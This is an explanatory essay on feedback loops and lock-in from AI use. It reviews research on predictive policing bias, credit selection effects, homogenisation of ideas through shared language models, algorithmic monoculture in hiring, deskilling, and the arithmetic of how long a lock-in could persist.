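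Reports from residents restrain the loop more, because people can call the police from streets that have no patrols. Ensign and colleagues also analysed a version in which residents' reports and patrols' discoveries count equally and residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. By their formula, the south in this example would settle at 53.6 percent, close to the correct 52.4. For two districts of Oakland, California, the formula gives the busier one about 60 percent, compared with a correct share of 56.7. The researchers emphasise that reports can't remove the error entirely, but in this simple model accurate reports remove most of it.

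The proposed correction is to discard more of the records from places that get more patrols. Suppose 1,000 patrols each have a 10 percent chance of finding an offence, and 900 of them go to the northern district and 100 to the southern. They find about 90 offences in the north and 10 in the south. If the department then drops each northern record with a 90 percent chance and each southern record with a 10 percent chance, about nine remain from each district. It could instead keep every record and divide each district's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100. Statisticians use this second method for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others.

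Ensign and colleagues tried the correction on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur. With the correction, the share of patrols fluctuated around the correct value instead of varying wildly between runs.

The correction needs at least a few patrols in every district, because it can't estimate crime where nobody patrols. If a district gets 1 percent of the patrols, each offence found there is counted a hundred times, so a single chance discovery can distort the estimate. The method also assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record an offence in every district. Ensign and colleagues concede that it might not work if records don't track true crime rates.

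### Oakland's drug records

The statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac had already looked for this loop in Oakland. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), they compared the city's drug arrests in 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's makeup. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, even though the estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city.

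They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records. It treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which tend to bring aftershocks:

forecast for a square = usual rate + a boost from each recent crime there, which fades with time.

Lum and Isaac recorded which squares the algorithm would have flagged for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced these patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

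So far, the algorithm had only copied a bias in the records. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would raise recorded offences in flagged squares by 20 percent, and fed the extra offences back into the algorithm. Its forecasts for the flagged squares rose further above its forecasts for other squares. This shows that the algorithm would amplify such an increase, but the 20 percent was an assumption. The estimate of drug use is also uncertain, because it applies national patterns to one city and counts users, while the police may have been looking for dealers.

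*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports PredPol's objection that its forecasts use neither drug offences nor arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. That deals with the objection about arrests but not the one about drugs, which matters because a burglary victim usually has a reason to call the police and a drug user doesn't.

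### The Los Angeles field trial

Three divisions of the Los Angeles police took part in a randomised trial of predictive policing between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target squares, each 500 feet across, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, drew that day's map, and the officers didn't know which. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on the algorithm's days with arrests on the analyst's days.

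Over 510 test days, the ethnic makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people accounted for 67 percent of arrests on the algorithm's days and 66 percent on the analysts'.

Inside the target squares, however, arrests almost doubled, from 169 on the analysts' days to 326 on the algorithm's, after adjusting for unequal numbers of days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's better choice of squares, since reported crimes in them also rose, from 1,699 to 3,672. In the Southwest squares, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, and their share of arrests from 70 to 76 percent. The change in share could easily be due to chance, but the numbers are too small to rule out a real difference.

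The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, so it would have found no difference if both had sent officers to the same over-policed streets. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. The design was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop, because the maps alternated at random from day to day, and any bias that built up in the crime records over several months could have affected both kinds of map.

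Two of the researchers also had an interest in the result. The Markup (2021) describes the study as the work of PredPol's founders, and R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* says that an earlier paper on the trial had several authors with a financial stake in the company. Random assignment limits how much such an interest could affect the arrest figures, but not how much it could affect the choice of what to compare.

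### Why simulations and field studies differ

The Oakland and Los Angeles results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Lum and Isaac compared an algorithm's targets with an estimate of actual drug use, while Brantingham and colleagues compared an algorithm's effects with those of existing practice. The Los Angeles algorithm also used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Victims and witnesses supply about 80 percent of crime reports and police at the scene about 6 percent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). In terms of the urn, a system that relies mainly on reports from victims and witnesses gives little weight to what patrols discover.

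Patrols can also prevent crime, an effect the Oakland simulation left out. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American city that changed its PredPol settings in November 2019. The program kept calculating the squares it would have chosen under the old settings, but officers no longer received them, so Jabri could compare similar squares with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 offences per 1,000 squares, with no sign that the crime had moved nearby. Jabri found weaker evidence that the patrols increased recorded traffic offences.

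So the effect of patrols on later forecasts depends on the offence. If patrols deter burglars, fewer burglaries enter the records, the forecast falls, and the patrols go elsewhere. If patrols discover traffic offences, a model that used those records would send more patrols to the same place. Jabri also found that the patrols widened the gap between Black and white arrests for serious violent crime and for traffic incidents. For violent crime, the gap grew because arrests of white people fell. This result is less reassuring than the one from Los Angeles. Jabri compared squares that got extra patrols with similar squares that didn't, whereas the Los Angeles trial sent patrols to target squares every day.

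A system that lists people instead of places can work like the one for traffic offences. In 2013 Chicago's police began using a list of people whom an algorithm had rated as likely to be involved in a shooting. The evaluation *Predictions put into practice* found that listed people were no more likely than a comparison group to become victims, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. It suggests that some officers used the list to find suspects. If those arrests had raised people's scores, police use of the list would have produced some of the data behind the scores.

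*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, simulates policing in Baltimore. It compares PredPol with two versions of hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. The researchers ran 20 simulations of 300 days in each of eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the crimes included and whether residents reported any. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven settings and spread officers most evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. But inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings with PredPol, compared with six for hot-spot policing based on a month of data and three for the version based on a longer history.

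The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes Semsar and colleagues included. When they used only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when they used all crimes, the patrols mostly drifted towards white ones. This suggests that such a loop doesn't always harm the same group. However, the simulation treats the city's crime records as complete, gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and assumes that patrols deter nobody. It therefore can't show how much crime was missing from the records, or whether the drift would occur on real streets. Randomised trials could help validate such models, as a speaker said at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025).

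Using only victims' reports weakens the loop but doesn't make the map accurate. Suppose two districts each have 100 robberies, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other. A model that assigns patrols in proportion to reports would send two-thirds of them to the first district every year, even if patrols had no effect on the data. Akpinar and colleagues found the same kind of error in a simulation based on a survey of crime victims in Bogotá, where predicted hot spots moved from districts with a lot of crime but few reports to districts where people reported more. It isn't always easy to guess which groups report more. In one American study they cite, assaults in which the victim and offender were both Black had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing.

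### Borrowers who would normally have been refused

Lenders occasionally get to see how applicants they would usually refuse handle their loans. In 2003 the credit researchers John Banasik, Jonathan Crook and Lyn Thomas published a study of a lender that had accepted almost all its applicants but recorded which ones its usual rule would have refused. This let the researchers train one model on the applicants who passed the rule and another on everyone accepted, then compare both models' predictions with what all the accepted applicants did.

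The two models were almost equally accurate, so the lender's usual refusals would have done little damage to its predictions. But when the researchers trained models only on applicants with better and better scores, the models became less accurate for applicants as a whole. Banks would normally test such models on the same kind of low-risk applicant, which made them look more accurate than they were, and the overestimate could be very large.

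This is good evidence that a gap in the data doesn't always ruin a model. But to learn that its gap was harmless, the lender had to lend to people it would usually have refused. Without such loans, a bank that is much too strict would see good test results and have no reason to look further.

Loi, Viganó and van der Plas (2020), in *The societal and ethical relevance of computational creativity*, apply the argument to a whole society, where AI systems that guide decisions would leave many possibilities untried. They point out that about 90 percent of start-ups fail. If a central model directed funding only to businesses likely to succeed, most start-ups would get none, and there would be no data on which of their products people wanted. The paper does not measure this effect. A government could limit it by leaving investors free to ignore the model.

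### When more data help

Collecting more of the same records doesn't supply the missing ones. Suppose a bank accepts 60 percent of its applicants and 90 percent of those repay, which is 54 percent of all applicants. The 40 percent it refused might all have repaid, or none might have, so the repayment rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 54 to 94 percent. A million more records of accepted applicants wouldn't narrow that range.

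Pooling data helps if the sources reflect different decisions. If a second bank lends to some of the people whom the first refuses, its records show whether they repaid. But if both banks use the same score and cutoff, the same people are missing from both sets of records. A central model that advised every lender would therefore remove much of the variation in decisions that makes pooled data informative.

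Pooling records can make weak evidence look strong. One arrest may leave entries in police, court, prison and probation files. A model that uses all four files could treat the entries as separate signs of risk, although they all result from one decision to patrol a particular street.

More sophisticated analysis of the same records also has limits. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that compares places with similar crime patterns and flags differences that might come from reporting. An auditor could use it to decide where to look, but the paper warns that finding such a difference doesn't provide an estimate of the crime missing from the records.

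A victim survey can supply that estimate because its organisers choose whom to interview regardless of where the police have been. According to *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a Bolivian household survey from 2025 implies that 13.7 percent of people had been victims of the listed crimes within 12 months, and that only 16.9 percent of them had made a formal report.

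To correct a map of crime, the police need reporting rates for each district. The American victim survey covers about 95,000 households, but Akpinar and colleagues note that it publishes rates only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. Bogotá's survey does give figures by district, but it covers about 10,000 people in 19 districts, or roughly 530 in each. If one in seven had been a victim, each district's reporting rate would be based on about 75 people and could be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

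A survey must also cover the right offences and get honest answers. Victim surveys miss most drug crime, which is why Lum and Isaac used a health survey. They trusted it more than police records partly because health officials can't arrest people who admit to using drugs. If a government put the survey's answers into the same database as its police files, respondents would have a reason to lie, and the police data could lose their best independent check.

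## Do ideas and choices converge when people consult the same model?

A victim survey is a useful check on police records because its respondents answer from their own experience. An opinion survey is a weaker check if its thousand respondents asked the same chatbot first, since their answers may contain little more information than the chatbot's. A widely used model could therefore weaken a society's checks on that model by making people's ideas and choices more alike.

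### Why a crowd needs independent guesses

The average of many guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose four people guess the number of sweets in a jar that holds 100. They say 60, 90, 130 and 140, so they miss by 30 on average, but the average of their guesses is 105. An adviser then tells all four that the answer is 140, and each moves halfway towards it. The new guesses are 100, 115, 135 and 140. The average miss improves to 22.5, but the average guess rises to 122.5, which is further from the true number than before.

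In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, let them revise each answer several times, and paid them for accuracy. Between attempts, some students saw other people's estimates and some did not. Among those who did, estimates moved closer together and confidence rose, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so agreement was a misleading sign of accuracy.

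The psychologist Simon Farrell replied that individual students' estimates had improved. Both findings can be true, as the example of the sweets shows. Looking at what others say helps a student who wants the right answer, but a government that wants to learn from a thousand students is better off if they answer independently.

Whom people listen to also matters. In a larger experiment from 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that groups became more accurate when everyone saw the estimates of a few peers and nobody had more influence than anyone else. When one person's estimate reached everybody, the group moved towards it, whether or not it was right. A chatbot with millions of users is in that person's position. But it may draw on far more information than a randomly chosen participant, so its influence could still make the group more accurate on questions it answers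 well.

### Better work, but more alike

Experiments with creative tasks have also found individual gains alongside a collective loss. In a study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some short-story writers could get ideas from a language model. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports that their stories were more novel and useful, and that the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another, because writers stayed close to the model's suggestions.

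The most extreme result comes from a toy design task. Judges rated the ideas of participants who used ChatGPT as more creative, but a later analysis found that only 6 percent of those ideas were unique, meaning that no other idea in the set had a similar meaning. All the ideas of people working without AI were unique. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports these figures, along with smaller losses of variety in the experiment's other tasks.

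Any kind of help might cause some of this narrowing. To test that, Barrett Anderson and colleagues compared ChatGPT with another creativity support tool, and ChatGPT's users produced ideas that differed less in meaning. Moon, Green and Kushlev compared essays by people with essays by GPT-4. The human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection, according to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026). This suggests how much variety could be lost if people stopped writing altogether. Few people hand over the whole task, so the loss from ordinary use is probably smaller.

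*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that working with an AI agent improved individual work and reduced effort, but collective diversity declined as more of the population used the same agent. Giving people more detailed control over the exchange, and using agents that behaved differently from one another, preserved more diversity.

These results are good evidence of narrowing, but most provide little evidence about whether people could reverse it. The same paper cites a follow-up study in which people's work remained more alike after they lost access to the AI. This suggests that the effect can outlast use of the tool, but it falls far short of showing that a society couldn't change course.

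Convergence isn't always bad either. The 2025 review describes a study in which 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis played better and converged on similar openings, perhaps because those openings are good. Variety is more valuable when nobody knows the best answer yet. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) argues that groups then need a pool of independently found solutions, and that settling on one too early destroys the pool. It cites research in which groups did better when their subgroups had only partial contact. For example, ten research teams may try ten approaches if they compare notes only every few months, but may all try the same one if they ask one model each morning.

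### How similar are different models' answers?

If the narrowing came from a single product, people could avoid it by using different ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models give different answers. They asked more than 70 language models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When two answers mean the same thing, their lists have a similarity close to 1.

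When the same model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by rival companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a range of iPhone cases. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

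In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers are hard to interpret without a proper comparison. Any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. In the critics' data, 20 to 32 percent of such pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But nobody had measured how similar human answers to the same questions would be.

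The critics also collected new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models. Rivers were again popular, appearing in 80.5 percent of the answers, but there were many rarer images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They increased variety just by changing the instructions, which suggests that the models can produce other ideas but don't do so by default.

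*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) has since added a human comparison, and found that the models' answers were more similar to each other than people's answers were in every language tested. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so switching models gave more variety than asking the same one again. The human comparison makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a product of the measure, although similarity scores can miss differences that a human reader would notice.

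For a government, it matters more whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined over 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, even when built by different companies. An official who checks one model's advice against another's therefore learns less from their agreement than she might think.

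### How an echo can pass for evidence

A chatbot that learns from its users can also make them too sure of what they already believe. Suppose a woman has measured the depth of a river ten times and thinks it is 3 metres. She tells a chatbot, which later repeats this estimate to her. If she takes this for a second opinion, she may feel as sure as if she had measured the river twenty times. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when a whole population makes this mistake.

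Their model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users who never talk to one another. In each round, the adviser and the users all measure the same unknown quantity with some random error. A user's private estimate is the average of her own measurements. Her combined belief also includes what the adviser told her in the previous round. The adviser forms its own combined belief from its measurements and from what all the users reported.

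We can count confidence in measurements, so that a confidence of 50 means someone is as sure as 50 independent measurements would justify. Trust is the fraction of another's confidence that someone accepts. Write a for the adviser's trust in each user and b for each user's trust in the adviser. Then

user's confidence = own measurements + b × adviser's confidence one round ago

adviser's confidence = own measurements + a × (N − 1) × user's confidence one round ago.

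Putting the second line into the first gives

user's confidence = own measurements + b × adviser's measurements + (N − 1) × a × b × user's confidence two rounds ago.

The last term is the echo, which is confidence that the users had already counted but that each user treats as new when it returns. If (N − 1) × a × b is less than 1, the echo fades and confidence grows roughly in proportion to the number of measurements. If the product is more than 1, the echo multiplies by that factor every two rounds. Measurements still arrive at a steady rate, so confidence grows faster than the evidence.

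With 100 users, trust of 0.1 in each direction is exactly at the threshold (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1), so any more trust is enough to cross it. The table tracks 100 users with trust below and above the threshold.

| Round | Measurements by everyone | User's confidence, trust 0.05 each way | User's confidence, trust 0.12 each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 13 | 60 |
| 20 | 2,020 | 27 | 561 |
| 30 | 3,030 | 41 | 3,797 |
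| 40 | 4,040 | 55 | 23,969 |

With trust of 0.12, each user is surer by round 30 than all the measurements anyone has made could justify.

The paper's theorem contains a slip: it is stated for the users' private estimates but proved for their combined beliefs. A private estimate is the average of a person's own measurements, so it approaches the truth even above the threshold, however much she trusts the adviser. The combined beliefs have zero chance of converging on the true value above the threshold, but they do converge on it at or below the threshold, although exactly at the threshold people still become overconfident.

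The users' final belief can be false but only slightly wrong. With trust of 0.12, their final error is typically about 4 percent of the error in a single measurement, because they average hundreds of measurements before the echo outweighs new measurements. The danger is greater if the early evidence has a shared flaw. Suppose everyone's first ten measurements are 10 units too high and all later ones are unbiased. A person who relied only on her own measurements would be off by 1 unit after 100 rounds and by 0.1 after 1,000. The users with trust of 0.12 would remain off by about 8.4 units forever, since the first ten rounds provide 84 percent of the weight in their final belief. So in this model, users' final beliefs depend on early evidence and are hard to change, which is harmful when everyone shares an early mistake.

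How easily a real population would cross the threshold is unclear. The model lets the adviser's total trust in its users grow with their number, so a million people who had all read the same article would count as a million independent sources. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the adviser's trust in each user were 1/(N − 1), the condition would reduce to b > 1, and the echo would grow only if users trusted the adviser more than themselves. The echo would disappear if the adviser could subtract what it had told users earlier, but a company that trains a chatbot on conversations has no simple way to do that.

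### A simulated population

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation that used conversations instead of equations. They had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum: whether public discourse had become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. Another copy of the model played an authority that could see the group's opinions. In each round, every agent consulted the authority and then restated its view in fewer than ten words.

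On each of the four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' views of Ginsburg started with an average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9. The result held in eight runs with different topics or starting opinions.

The instructions probably account for part of this. They told the agents that the authority was an expert, forbade them to call the issue complex, and required an unambiguous stance. They also told the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs, so opinions could disappear more easily than new ones could appear. Neither the agents nor the authority received new evidence that might have changed their minds. And since they were all the same model, they may have drifted towards that model's leanings rather than towards a view the group had formed.

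The simulation shows that such a loop can produce convergence, but it doesn't show how often this would happen among people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found herding in other populations of identical language models that received accumulated recommendations. Nobody retrained those models during the experiment, so a visible record of earlier choices was enough to create the loop.

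### What people asked ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT on another website over one year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, from broad subjects to specific ideas. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

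The main measure of diversity is based on the smallest branch of the tree that contains two of the users' concepts, chosen at random. Diversity is 1 if the two concepts are unrelated, because that branch is then the whole tree, and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity would be 0.5 if every such branch held a thousand.

The researchers first tested whether diversity fell over time. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. People may have used the two models for different tasks, but Qiu and colleagues doubt this explains the whole difference.

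They then looked at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If companies train new versions on people's recent words, and the new versions reinforce those words, diversity should start to fall faster after a switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. Results on other measures mostly agreed for the first GPT-3.5 update but were unclear for the second. In a lay summary, Qiu and colleagues describe "noticeable and sustained drops" in variety after new releases, but this test detects a change in the slope of a trend, not a sudden fall in its level.

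A final set of tests followed the heaviest 1 percent of users and adjusted for differences between them, such as language and length of conversation. All six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. The result on the main measure just missed the usual cutoff; if updates had no effect, there would be a 7 percent chance of a result at least this strong. The six measures draw on much the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

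The design assumes that nothing else changed the trend around the dates of the switches. A change in who visited the website, or in politics, could have done so. A new version might also have attracted more questions about certain tasks because it was better at them, without having learned anything from users. The model would then have influenced people, but there would be no loop. The data also record what people typed, not what they believed. A nurse who asks only about medicine this month may hold the same range of political opinions as before.

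Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". The best test would randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot and follow them for a long time. Companies could do this easily, and outsiders might be able to run a smaller test with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's answers, as researchers have done with search results.

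Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, explain why such evidence is so rare. They use "coevolution" to mean the process in which people and algorithms keep influencing each other. To observe it, a researcher needs to know what the system recommended, how people responded, and when and how the company retrained the system on those responses. Platforms rarely publish any of this. Most studies therefore cover only one part of the loop. For example, one study of a music platform found that users bought more after they received recommendations, and that their purchases became more similar to each other's.

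### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

A shared tool can also lower the overall quality of decisions, even if each person decides better than before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for firms that compete to hire from the same group of candidates.

Suppose two firms each want one person, and there are two equally strong candidates and one weak one. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can ask its own recruiter to rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a software company, which sells the same one to both. The recruiters judge independently of each other. Out of 100 rankings, the weak candidate comes:

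| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Software | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The software is better for a firm that chooses first, because it picks the weak candidate only 10 percent of the time. It's also better for a firm that chooses after a rival's own recruiter has taken one of the strong candidates. In that case, the software ranks the weak candidate above the remaining strong one 30 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a recruiter.

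If both firms use recruiters, the first to choose hires the weak candidate 20 percent of the time. In the other 80 percent of cases, the second firm has a 35 percent chance of hiring her, so its overall risk is 28 percent. Each firm is equally likely to choose first or second, so its average risk is 24 percent. If both use the software, the first firm hires the software's first choice, with a 10 percent risk, and the second hires its second choice, with a 40 percent risk. Each firm's average risk is then 25 percent.

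| Who uses the software | Firm A's risk of hiring the weak candidate | Firm B's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24% | 24% |
| Only firm A | 17% | 25.8% |
| Both | 25% | 25% |

Firms A and B each lower their own risk by using the software, whatever the other does. So both use it, and both do worse than if neither had, because a mistake in the shared ranking affects both firms' choices, whereas a second recruiter would take a fresh look at the candidates.

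Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that this can happen for a broad class of rankings, even without an unexpected shock or bad luck. In one common model of errors, there is always a tool that ranks candidates more accurately than the recruiters but makes both firms worse off. The damage can be small, though. In one of their examples, with three firms and four candidates, the average quality of the people hired falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another, the loss is about 4 percent.

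The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under another standard model of those errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in some cases firms do better by sharing one. A much better tool helps everyone. If the software put the weak candidate first in only 5 rankings and second in 25, each firm's risk would fall to 15 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which studies a related hiring market, concludes that monoculture in that market does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare". It leaves open how large the loss could be in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model.

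Some people can lose a great deal even when the average outcome looks fine. Suppose each employer wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. If three employers make independent errors, the chance that all three reject the same good applicant is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If they use the same software and so make the same errors, the chance is 20 percent. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that correlated biases in language models also make this kind of exclusion unequal. As with refused borrowers, no employer would have a record that could reveal the mistake.

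### Reasons to expect less convergence

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI also gives people access to expertise they couldn't otherwise afford, and may show them alternatives they hadn't considered. A farmer who used to ask only his neighbours might learn about crops that nobody in his village grows. If he planted them, the village would grow a wider range of crops, even if villages in different countries became more alike. The 2025 review adds that AI can help researchers connect separate disciplines.

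Convergence also depends on how people use the model. The paper on herding reports that in an experiment where participants revised one another's stories, groups of only AI agents lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes its agents as methodologically diverse, so models don't give uniform results in every kind of work.

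Older research on recommendation systems gives another reason for caution. Some randomised trials and simulations support the common expectation that these systems create echo chambers, in which users mostly meet views they already hold. Other studies do not, and Qiu and colleagues report that systematic reviews have reached no firm conclusion. Even a plausible feedback loop with billions of users can be hard to detect, because the effect may be small or other influences on people's opinions may be stronger.

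Chatbots also have sources of knowledge besides their users. A company can train a model on mathematical problems with answers a computer can check, or let it look up official statistics. In Hardt's terms, these are stable signals. In the model with one adviser, if the adviser measured more accurately, the final belief would be closer to the truth, but the threshold wouldn't change, so users above it would still become far too confident. On questions of value, such as how Ginsburg should be remembered, there are no measurements to make.

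Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising assistants to reflect each user's views replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and their mathematics also applies to a single user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in which an assistant that fits its user's preferences earns her trust, so she relies on it more and it keeps steering her towards the preferences it learned earlier. Such users could remain as different from one another as they were at the start, even as each found it harder to change her mind.

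## How long could such a lock-in last?

A user who suspects that her assistant keeps steering her back to her old opinions can close her account the same day, but a government that has planned its colleges with a central model for twenty years can't leave so quickly. Whether it can leave at all depends on what it has given up in the meantime. Even a lock-in of fifteen years matters, because a town that goes that long without a good college has failed a generation of students. Some writers use the term only for more extreme cases. *Here Are The Pathways*, a blog post on lock-in risk, reserves it for features of the world that stay stable for centuries or longer.

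### How leaving gets harder

Officials who stop making a kind of decision may lose the skill to make it. Some direct measurements of such a loss come from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths, sometimes with software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of doctors in Poland who had begun to use such software routinely. In examinations done without it, the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent before the software arrived to 22.4 percent afterward. The study only compared these two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

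Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no similar loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations in the first phase and 27.2 percent in the last. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, they showed no lasting gain or loss.

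The Norwegian result is reassuring, but the test was short. For the experienced doctors, the last phase came on average less than ten months after the first, and the margin of error includes a possible fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

A ministry could lose more skill than these doctors did, because the doctors kept performing colonoscopies, whereas officials who accept a model's budget stop drawing up budgets. If 4 percent of a ministry's planners also leave each year and nobody trains replacements, 44 out of 100 remain after twenty years, and they are out of practice. The decline can start before the model arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have less reason to learn a skill once they expect a machine to take it over. A university that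 expects the ministry to stop hiring planners may close its planning degree, and the resulting shortage gives the ministry a reason to buy the model.

Records and procedures also lapse. Suppose the ministry used to inspect its colleges, but stopped in the model's third year because the model could estimate quality from graduates' earnings. In year fifteen, a minister who wants to decide without the model has no inspection reports from the past twelve years, no inspectors, and perhaps no legal power to send any. She can restart inspections, but they will take several rounds to show which colleges are improving.

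Meanwhile, the system gains defenders. Jedlička expects that workers at AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc, because their livelihoods depend on the system's growth. In the ministry's case, the welding colleges would join them. The textile colleges would have had good reason to oppose them, but they have closed and have no staff left to lobby.

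The critics who remain depend on the system's own data. A member of parliament who suspects that good courses are closing has to make her case from records of the courses that stayed open. Kulveit and colleagues expect that reviewing an AI's decisions may take more AI, and a small opposition party might have to rent that AI from the ministry's supplier.

All of this can happen without any machine seizing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that control exists at different levels and that people can lose it to systems far less capable than a superintelligence. A ministry that can't fund a single course without its model has lost control of the colleges, but the parliament above it may still be able to abolish the model and pay for a replacement. With enough money,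 a country could probably retrain planners, restart inspections and commission its own surveys within about ten years. These obstacles can explain why a lock-in would last decades, but not centuries.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose a country votes every four years, and each election has a one in five chance of producing a government that is willing and able to abandon the model. That works out at roughly a 5 percent chance of escape per year. If the yearly chance is p and never changes, the chance that the lock-in lasts at least n years is

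(1 − p)ⁿ.

Its half-life, the time after which it has an even chance of having ended, is

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Yearly chance of escape | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |

A lock-in has an even chance of lasting a million years if the chance of escaping it is about one in 1.4 million each year. So anyone who predicts that a lock-in will be permanent has to explain what would keep the yearly chance of escape that close to zero, even during war, famine or a disputed succession.

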